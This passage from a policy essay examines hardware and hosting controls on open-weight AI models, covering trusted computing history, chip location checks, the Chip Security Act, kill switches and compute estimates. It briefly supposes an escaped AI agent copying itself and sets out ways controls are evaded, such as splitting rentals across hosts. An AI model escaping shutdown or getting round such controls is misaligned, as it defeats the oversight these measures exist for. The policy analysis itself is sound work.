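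Peter Biddle led Palladium at Microsoft. In the same year, he and his colleagues argued in their darknet paper that copy protection would keep failing, so at least some of the people building Palladium had modest hopes for it as DRM.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, made the most detailed case against both projects in his *Trusted Computing FAQ*, first published in 2002. He thought their main effect would be economic. At the time, a law firm that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office had to buy new software, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need permission from each of them before it could open those documents in another program. Microsoft could then charge the firm more for Office, because switching would be more expensive.

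Anderson also feared censorship. If software companies could withdraw permission to open a file, courts and governments would order them to do so, and a document might become unreadable on every computer at once.

His argument about free software applies almost exactly to open-weight models. A company could take a free program, have it certified for trusted computing and publish the code, as its licence required. Anyone could still change the code, but the new version would not match the certificate, so other computers and services would reject it. People would keep the legal right to modify the program but lose most of the benefit. A model allowlist would do the same to someone who fine-tuned a public model.

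Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He objected mainly to a computer that would systematically disobey its owner, rather than to any particular use. In one of his examples, a manager emails an employee an order to do something illegal, and the employee can't print or forward the email, which later becomes unreadable. He also expected computers to download new restrictions automatically, so owners could never be sure what their computers would allow later.

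### The defence, and Schoen's compromise

Microsoft said that Palladium would be off until the user switched it on, and that existing programs would run as before. Its purpose was to protect things like banking passwords even when the rest of the computer had a virus. Anderson and Stallman gave this real benefit rather little weight.

David Safford, a researcher at IBM, replied to critics of the TPM. The chip recorded what the computer ran but didn't stop it from running anything, and the owner could turn it off. IBM had designed it to resist malicious software, and it had little protection against an owner with tools, so Safford thought it was a poor choice for DRM. This was a good prediction, and for the same reasons the TPM in today's PCs would be a weak foundation for controls on the owner.

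Anderson answered that an off switch may be worth little in practice, because a user who turned trusted computing off would lose whatever required it. The *Battlefield* players who turned on Secure Boot faced roughly the same choice.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed a compromise in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* in 2003. He examined four features separately and thought each could help a computer's owner: isolating programs in memory, protecting the keyboard and screen from spying, locking stored data, and remote attestation. But he thought the design of remote attestation failed to separate revealing an intruder's changes to the computer from revealing the owner's.

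Schoen's "owner override" would separate them. An owner who was physically at the machine could have it produce a signed statement describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus couldn't do this because it couldn't be physically present. An employer could still check its staff's computers because, as their owner, it would control the override. But if a bank insisted on a particular browser for no good reason, a customer could use another one and have the computer report the one the bank required.

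With the owner override, no outsider could rely on attestation to constrain a computer's owner. Schoen accepted that this would rule out DRM, and it would also have ruled out anti-cheat checks, which many players want. The industry did not adopt the override. On an AI chip, it would let the owner attest to running the original model while running an altered one. Anyone who wants attestation to constrain home users therefore has to reject Schoen's compromise.

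Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003, and in 2004 it said it was redesigning the system because software developers didn't want to rewrite their programs for it. Most of the plan never shipped. The bad publicity probably hurt the project, but it would have struggled even without opposition because developers didn't want it.

### Direct anonymous attestation

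One privacy objection to the TPM had a technical solution. Each TPM has a unique key from the factory. If it signed every statement with that key, any website could recognise the computer, as with the Pentium III's serial number, except that nobody could fake the TPM's identity.

In the first version of the standard, a third party would issue the TPM fresh keys for signing. But the third party would know which computer had which key, and could tell the websites. In 2004 Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP published direct anonymous attestation, which removes the need to trust anyone with that knowledge.

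The TPM first creates a secret number. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks that the TPM is genuine and signs the number without seeing it. When a website later requests proof, the TPM uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the issuer's signature on a secret number, without revealing the number or the signature. The website can then confirm that the TPM is genuine but can't identify it, even by comparing records with the issuer.

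The TPM also sends a pseudonym,

*N* = *b*^*f*,

calculated in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from *N* to *f*. If the TPM picks a new random *b* for each visit, the website can't link one visit to the next. If *b* is instead derived from the website's name, the same computer always has the same pseudonym there, but a different one at every other site. A shop could then recognise a returning customer without being able to compare notes with the bank.

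The pseudonym also limits the damage from a stolen secret. If someone extracts *f* from a TPM and publishes it, every website can calculate *b*^*f* and reject any pseudonym that matches. If the thief keeps *f* private, websites that use a fixed *b* may notice 10,000 film requests a day from one pseudonym, but a thief who makes fewer requests might never be noticed.

Later versions of the TPM standard included direct anonymous attestation, and Intel used a variant of it in SGX. This method addresses the fear of tracking very well, but it doesn't affect Anderson's or Stallman's main objections, because a service can still turn away everyone with unapproved software without knowing who they are.

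Operating licences couldn't use this protection either, because the authority has to know which chip it is licensing.

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to web browsers. A website could have requested a signed statement from a third party, such as Google on an Android phone, that the visitor's browser and device were genuine. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games.

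Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the proposal, as did the smaller browser companies Brave and Vivaldi and the EFF. Their main objection was that whoever signed the statements would decide which browsers and operating systems counted as genuine. Popular sites might then lock out new browsers and people who use unusual accessibility software. Google's browser, Chrome, had well over half the market, so Google would have been judging its competitors.

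As a safeguard, the engineers had suggested that browsers withhold the statement on a small, random share of visits, to discourage websites from rejecting everyone without one. If the share were 5%, a shop that did so would lose one in twenty of its honest customers. Like Schoen's override, this would have let websites use attestation as evidence about a visitor but not rely on it to block people. Critics doubted that Google would keep the safeguard once websites complained.

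Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower version for web pages shown inside Android apps. Apple had introduced a similar system a year earlier, with much less protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a website confirm that a visitor has a genuine Apple device and skip the usual test for bots. Someone without a token can normally take the test instead, so Apple's system mostly saves its customers time.

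### What became standard

The TPM itself was widely adopted. Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, used it for BitLocker, which encrypts the computer's disk. The TPM releases the key only if the start-up software is unchanged, so a thief can't read the disk by removing it or by starting the computer with other software. Microsoft has required a TPM for Windows 11 since 2021, so nearly every new PC has one.

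BitLocker also gives the computer's owner a recovery key to type in if the check fails after a repair. This is possible because the lock is meant to keep out other people. A lock on AI models could not come with a recovery key, since the owner is the person it is meant to stop.

Secure start-up followed a similar course. When Microsoft introduced Secure Boot with Windows 8 in 2012, free software groups worried that people would no longer be able to install Linux. Microsoft required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn it off or add their own keys, but forbade this on tablets with ARM processors. PC owners had been installing whatever they liked for decades and expected to continue, whereas buyers of a new kind of tablet had nothing to lose. (Microsoft later let PC makers decide whether to include the off switch.)

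Attempts to use attestation against PC owners mostly stalled. Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs depended on a feature that Intel later removed, and browser attestation never arrived. In 2015, Stallman added a note to his essay saying that the TPM had failed as a basis for DRM and was not dangerous. By 2022 he had changed his mind, partly because Android apps had begun to make serious use of attestation.

Phones and online games are the main exceptions, and CNAS cites both iPhone app controls and anti-cheat checks as evidence that the technology for on-chip governance is already in wide use. These cases suggest that owners will accept a control that restricts them if they get something for it, or if they never had the freedom it removes. *Battlefield* players tolerate checks on their own PCs because the same checks apply to cheaters on the other team. Most iPhone buyers have never owned an iPhone that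 ran unapproved apps, and many value the protection from malicious apps.

A lock on gaming cards would have neither advantage, because people already use these cards to run any model they like and would get nothing in return for the lock. It would resemble Palladium more than the iPhone. Data-centre accelerators are a more promising place for a control, because their buyers might accept one in exchange for permission to import the chips.

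### Nvidia, China and a switch that may not exist

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell it in China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating and disabling chips was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. Even so, Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

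China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Even so, American proposals for a control gave China a reason to distrust chips that apparently didn't contain it.

Nvidia published its post against backdoors a few days later. The post argues that Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and that a built-in switch would be a single weak point through which an attacker could disable them. Nvidia compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It does not object to software for monitoring or remote wiping if the software is optional and the customer controls it.

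The worry about a single weak point is well founded, as the leak of HDCP's master key showed, and an attacker who corrupted or shut down a licensing system might stop many chips at once. But in 2021 Nvidia sold and advertised hardware with a mining limiter that customers couldn't switch off and some didn't want, so its objection can't be to every restriction outside the owner's control.

CNAS tried to answer the charge of spying in a report published a year and a half before Nvidia made it, arguing that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. Under the approach CNAS prefers, the chip proves a claim its owner makes, such as how much computation a training run used, while keeping the code and data private. Requiring operating licences mainly for data-centre chips would also leave most scanners and cars unaffected.

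This is a good answer on privacy and secrecy but a weaker one on control, because even a publicly known licence lets an authority stop somebody else's machine. Nvidia's post is mostly about switches that act without the user's knowledge and consent. Users would know about an operating licence, but their consent is doubtful if every comparable chip requires one.

### Function creep and trust between states

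Vipra argues that hardware controls would be harmful even if they leaked no data. Her first concern is function creep, in which a government introduces a technology for one purpose and then uses it for others. She gives the example of police who adopt facial recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. She expects that a government able to shut down dangerous computing would be tempted to shut down computing that is merely inconvenient, or that competes with a favoured company.

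The CNAS report gives this argument some support. It says that governments needn't use the security features immediately once they are in the most powerful chips, and that having them installed would allow "rapid and flexible responses" to new threats. That flexibility would appeal to a government facing an unfamiliar technology, but it means the owner buys a chip without knowing what the rules will be, which is close to what Stallman warned about.

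Vipra's second concern is that states would have to trust the country that makes the chips. CNAS hopes on-chip verification would make new international agreements possible, because each side could check the other's training runs. Vipra replies that the United States could require monitored chips for everyone else while making unmonitored ones for itself, or keep a hidden way into the monitoring, and no other country could rule this out. Publishing the design and letting foreign engineers inspect samples would help with hidden access, but ruling out a separate batch of chips made elsewhere would require factory inspections.

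She also expects controls to push other countries into making their own chips. China has expanded its chip industry under export controls, and China, India and the EU all support RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors. China's treatment of the H20 in 2025, a year after her essay, is consistent with this prediction. If the country targeted by the controls switched to other chips, the controls would still apply to everyone who kept buying American ones.

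Vipra doubts that volunteers could help people escape the controls, as PGP's creator did with restrictions on encryption, because making advanced chips is enormously expensive. She therefore wants policymakers to reject the controls before anyone builds them.

### Nvidia's position in late 2026

Nvidia has changed its position since its 2025 post. Around 30 November 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

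Huang told the Senate in written testimony on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also called open models "important to America's freedom to innovate".

Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict the title of the 2025 post, because it is neither secret nor a kill switch. But Nvidia defended monitoring in that post as something customers choose, and it is now compulsory for these cloud companies. The obstacle was apparently not technical. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said the company could implement the bill's tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed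 this, and its industry association had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible".

Nvidia has therefore become much more open to reporting where chips are, but it has not publicly changed its position on disabling them or restricting which models they run.

### Are weights protected speech?

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not, although it said it opposed a ban.

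An American law of this kind would raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. An appeals court considered a similar question about computer code in 2001, when the magazine *2600* appealed against the order not to publish DeCSS. The court ruled that code is speech but that Congress could still regulate what the code does, and it upheld the order.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers read each other's code to learn how something works, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

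Another article on the legal website Lawfare takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a good claim to be pure speech. A law restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. The article accepts that this is contestable and would still leave room for regulation.

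Other writers focus on a model's outputs. Bartholdi's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects them because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because AI companies make editorial choices when they train a model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that an output need not be anyone's speech. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, nobody at OpenAI has to hold that opinion, so nobody is communicating it. But the article doesn't conclude that every law on weights or outputs would be constitutional.

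Most of this debate concerns publishing weights. A hardware control would take effect when someone runs a model they already have, so the right to receive ideas may matter more than the right to publish them. On Bartholdi's view, a law requiring chips to block a model would prevent people from reading something they had chosen to read, while on Rozenshtein's, it would restrict the use of a machine.

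The kind of control would matter too, because American courts are more tolerant of rules that don't depend on content. A cap on computation or a licence for the chip applies regardless of the model or its output. An allowlist is much more open to legal challenge, because an official would decide which models people may run, probably based on the models' answers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before anyone could show them. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and bear the burden of proof. An authority with two million models to examine would struggle to decide quickly.

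Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the rule after manufacturers had spent years implementing it in chips. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Nvidia could voluntarily add an allowlist without raising the question, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

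## Do controls on chips and hosts reach people who use public weights?

Rules about where chips are, or who may rent them, don't depend on what a model outputs, so they avoid most of the free-speech problem. They also don't require anyone to recognise an altered model. The US government already restricts exports of AI chips, and Congress is considering checks on where exported chips end up. Other proposals cover hosts, meaning companies that rent out computers, run models for customers or distribute weights. How far these controls constrain someone with public weights depends mainly on how many chips they need and whether they own them.

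### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification estimates how far away a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and replies at once, and the server checks both the signature and the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

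100 × *t* kilometres

away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. (Radio signals travel about half as fast again, so a cautious regulator would allow for 750.)

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. Singapore is about 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore by fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule Shanghai out, but one in 60 would prove very little, because the chip might be in Shanghai or in Singapore on a congested network. Regulators therefore need servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

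CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of signal delay. This is accurate enough to distinguish most countries, though Hong Kong and central Shenzhen are only about 20 miles apart. Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but it works badly inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

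The signature proves only that whoever replied has the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key, which would let another machine answer in the chip's place. They propose instead to identify each GPU by small differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

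A chip that is switched off can't reply to a timing check. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, and suggests combining them with inspections. If a chip doesn't reply for a long time, that is still a reason to investigate, especially if the owner said it would be running by then.

Even a perfectly accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location also doesn't show which model is running. Someone in Singapore with a properly registered accelerator could pass every check while using a public model without its safeguards.

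### Smuggled chips

The US government wants location checks because smugglers get around its export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together these would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that the true number is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to estimate the rest with statistical models.

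In one of these schemes, smugglers took more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace other chips that probably reached China through universities and through Southeast Asia. Smuggling is easier because most of these chips are made outside the United States, and each may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user.

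CSET compared five ways of checking where chips are: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged each by whether the result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Feldgoise still says that timing checks have serious limitations, and recommends inspections as a supplement.

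Timing checks are also cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, less than the price of 40 accelerators at $30,000 each. According to the paper, companies could probably add the checks to chips with software alone.

Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings. This is a reasonable aim for slowing down a company that needs 100,000 chips to train a model, but it helps much less with public weights, because a single eight-chip server can run a large public model. If location checks had stopped 90% of the 450,000 chips, the remaining 45,000 would still fill more than 5,600 such servers.

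Chip controls may have more effect before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterward. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports stricter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its weights, so a chip shortage could delay its next public model, but it would not affect the models people already have.

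### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the aim was to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

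*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main terms of that version. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be a timing check or a periodic audit of the site where the chips are supposed to be. Companies would have to tell the department if the mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location or if they found evidence of tampering.

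The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. The first deadline was 180 days in the May 2025 version. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered a revised text for the House version of the annual defence bill. This text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the one-year deadline but makes the reporting rule optional. It also specifies that the law would not direct the department to require kill switches, geofences (which would stop a chip from working in the wrong place) or physical changes to chips. The law wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States or to products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres.

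Someone running a public model on a gaming card or a Mac would therefore notice no difference, wherever they lived, and neither would an American company with its own server full of accelerators. A foreign university would have to account for its accelerators, but could run whatever it liked on them.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Act to their version of the defence bill, along with two other bills meant to deny China AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support makes the Act more likely to pass, but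 at that point lawmakers were still trying to get it into the final package.

One of the American chip industry's two objections to the Act is technical, that tracking might not be feasible. This is hard to reconcile with Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia. He said the company "never put anything in writing", but its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia's decision in November to require location checks for some foreign cloud companies also weakens the objection, although Nvidia has given no start date.

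The commercial objection is stronger. ITI, another industry group, argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would make foreign customers distrust American technology and turn to alternatives. ITI accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify locations voluntarily. China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 in 2025 shows that such distrust can reduce sales, even if China had other reasons to discourage purchases of that chip.

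### What a host can see

Hosts differ in what they know about their customers. A company that rents out whole servers knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but normally not which model they are running. A company that runs an open-weight model itself and sells the answers knows which model it is and receives every request. A site such as Hugging Face can see which files it distributes, but not what happens after a download.

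Companies that host open models and sell access to them have nearly all the powers that a developer gives up by publishing weights. They can refuse to offer altered versions, filter requests and close accounts. Many people use the largest open models through these companies because they can't afford the hardware. Legally requiring the companies to keep safeguards on would constrain these people at fairly low cost. But a customer who disliked the restrictions could rent a server and run an altered model on it.

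Identity checks would make renting that server less anonymous. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be useful for hacking. The company wouldn't have to report a customer who only ran a public model, but it would have their name on file, which would help the police afterwards and might deter anyone who didn't want to be found.

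An incident in June 2026 showed how little some hosts know about who their customers are. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off the models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later removed the controls (NCUSCR, *Open or Closed*).

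The order worked, in the crude sense that nobody could use the models, because Anthropic had never published the weights. If it had, the department could have stopped Anthropic's own service, but every other host and everyone with a private copy could have kept running the models. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

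The weight file itself is a poor place to apply controls. American export rules have long excluded most software that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open ones, and before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Governments can still control what a user has to get from somebody else, such as new accelerators, rented computing or continued access to a hosted model's answers.

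### Ordering a shutdown

Governments could also order a host to cut off a customer in an emergency. Several American politicians have proposed such AI "kill switches", and in September 2026 California's governor issued an executive order to advance one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) argues that these proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

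*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise et al., 2026) examines each level of technology that an AI system needs, from chips and data centres to the network and the software through which it acts. For each level, it identifies who is technically able to intervene, who may be neither the developer nor the owner. Interventions can be narrow or broad. A network operator might block one address or many, and a data centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

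They also argue that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal is misusing a company's hosted model, the company can close the criminal's account, or a network operator can block the criminal's address. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures that disrupt other people more. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident is coming from, what would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

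There are few ways to stop someone from misusing public weights at home. The developer can't shut the model off, and no host is involved. The chip has no built-in way to stop it either, unless it was made to require something like an operating licence. An internet provider could disconnect the house, or the police could seize the computer, but someone would first have to trace the harm to that address. Disconnecting the house would stop an attack on other people's computers, but the model would still answer its owner's questions.

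A shutdown order is much more practical for rented servers. The host can switch off a machine in minutes, and the customer can't prevent it. The customer may still have a copy of the weights and can try to rent another machine, so the order gives the authorities time to find the customer.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

Running a single copy of a leading open model takes little hardware. At 4 bits per weight, Meta's Muse Spark Open fits on six 80-gigabyte accelerators, which in practice means one server with eight. Running thousands of AI agents takes far more hardware because every agent is constantly producing text.

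DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures about its service in early 2025, which allow a rough estimate of how many people one accelerator can serve. Its model had 671 billion weights and used 37 billion of them for each token. Muse Spark Open is slightly larger on both counts. Over one day, an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 accelerators, an export version of the H100, produced 168 billion tokens. That is about 1,070 tokens a second for each accelerator, including those processing customers' prompts. Each customer received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so one accelerator served about 50 people at once.

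If an agent writes 20 tokens a second without a break, *A* agents need roughly

20 × *A* ÷ 1,070

accelerators, subject to a minimum of one server to hold the model. For 10,000 agents, that is 187.

This estimate is probably too low, because agents read much more than people chatting do. DeepSeek's model typically held about 5,000 tokens of text in memory, whereas an agent working on a large program may need 100,000 or more, so an accelerator can serve fewer agents at once. DeepSeek also gained efficiency by spreading its model over many servers, which a small operator can't do. The table therefore includes a case with a tenth of DeepSeek's efficiency. Newer accelerators are considerably faster, so the real figure for a well-equipped operator may be between the two cases.

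| Agents running at once | Accelerators at DeepSeek's efficiency | Accelerators at a tenth of that efficiency | Rental cost per day, at $4 per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | $770 |
| 100 | 8 | 19 | $770 to $1,800 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 187 | $1,800 to $18,000 |
| 10,000 | 187 | 1,870 | $18,000 to $180,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,870 | 18,700 | $180,000 to $1.8 million |

One server draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, which a house can supply after some electrical work. A company or a successful criminal group could buy one and never deal with a host. But 187 accelerators fill 24 servers and draw about 240 kilowatts, so the operator has to rent them or build something that neighbours and the electricity company will notice. Controls on hosts therefore start to matter between about 20 accelerators and a few hundred.

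Most proposed thresholds are higher than this. The embedded off-switches are meant to stop the misuse of 10,000 chips or more, which is enough for over 50,000 agents even in the inefficient case. Running 10,000 agents as efficiently as DeepSeek's service would take 187 accelerators, so a rule that started at 1,000 would miss them. A rule that started at 100 would catch them only if the operator rented all 187 from one company. Renting two servers from each of 12 companies would keep every order at 16 accelerators. To prevent that, hosts would have to compare their records or check the identity of everyone who rented even one server.

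Hosts could plausibly check every customer's identity, as mobile phone companies in many countries do. This would be less intrusive than inspecting models, and it wouldn't require guessing what a customer was doing. But criminals can use stolen identities, and a host that wants the business may not check carefully.

### Harms that need only one server

Many of the harms people worry about require far fewer than 10,000 agents. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one answer and could wait overnight for it.

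Finding security flaws takes more work but not much more hardware. Each of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks cost $1,000, which would pay for 31 hours on an eight-accelerator server at $4 per accelerator-hour. One person who owns such a server could therefore produce several attacks a week without renting any hardware.

Even large-scale fraud may need only one server. Suppose a scam takes 5,000 tokens of messages per victim. One server could write to about 148,000 people a day at DeepSeek's efficiency, or nearly 15,000 at a tenth of that efficiency. The scammer would find it much harder to get that many phone numbers and to collect the money without being caught. Banks, phone companies and email services are better placed to stop this than suppliers of computing.

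Some harms do depend on scale. A group that wanted to break into thousands of organisations at once, with agents working on each for days, would need hundreds or thousands of accelerators. So would an escaped agent trying to run many copies of itself. A host that refused such customers would make a difference, although a patient group could do the same work slowly. On one or more servers, 100 agents could do in 100 days what 10,000 agents do in one day. In the meantime, organisations could fix the flaws the agents were exploiting, so even a delay of a few weeks might prevent a lot of damage.

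### The proposed ban on Chinese models

A government could also ban the models and leave hosts and companies to enforce the ban. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, partly to protect investment in American models. Beijing was apparently considering its own restrictions on exporting Chinese AI, including open weights.

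The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a company, such as chips or software, but doesn't by itself stop an American from downloading the company's model. A ban on use would need another legal basis, and the case of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, suggests how it might work. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States, but said that people who kept using it wouldn't face penalties. Antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, but a downloaded model doesn't need them, so the same approach would barely affect existing users.

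Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government must be able to restrict open models that fail a safety assessment, or the assessments will be unenforceable. It quotes AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

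Peng is right about the file, but he underestimates how many people depend on legitimate companies. If American hosts could no longer run Kimi K3, many customers who can't afford 18 accelerators would lose access to it or have to go abroad. Some of those customers may be criminals, but the restriction would mainly hurt everyone else, including security teams that rely on Chinese models, as Hugging Face's did. A ban on hosting one dangerous model would be easier to justify than a ban on all models from one country.

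### Moving to another host or country

Users who lose one host may find another. The best evidence comes from the chip trade, where export controls led to smuggling on a very large scale. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also use foreign computing power without taking delivery of any chips. A rule that covered chip sales but not rentals would do little to prevent this.

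The evidence from hosted models is weaker. The day after the US government's order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, which any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in development before the order, since nobody develops a model in a day or two, though Lawfare presents the releases as the market's reply to it. The episode shows that Z.ai saw a chance to win customers, but not how many it won.

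A customer who moved might not have to run the model themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give their weights away to sell the services around them. American legal duties on hosts might therefore send some customers to Chinese hosts, where American police would be less likely to see their records. China's government might still act against customers who attacked Chinese targets.

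Small users can move much more easily than large ones. Many companies around the world can rent out eight accelerators, but far fewer have 1,870 available at short notice. Even Moonshot ran out of capacity for its own model within days. Someone who needed thousands would have to persuade one of a fairly small number of companies to take them on, or spread the work over many. If the United States and its allies agreed on the same duties, a large user would have few places left to go, but a small user could still choose a careless host or buy a server.

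Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises governments to assume that people will get round any single point of control, and to combine several. This makes sense for large users, because someone who deceives a cloud company about their identity may still be detected by how many chips they use. But combining location checks, identity checks and shutdown orders adds very little when someone runs public weights on their own server, because they can truthfully report where the server is, have no host to identify themselves to, and can keep the machine offline.

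## Could future weights be released so that only controlled chips can run them?

Ordinary weights are hard to control after release because the file works on any machine with enough memory. A developer could instead encrypt its next model's weights before publishing them and give the key only to approved chips. Like DRM, this would depend on keeping the key secret. It would not restrict weights that are already public, since those need no key.

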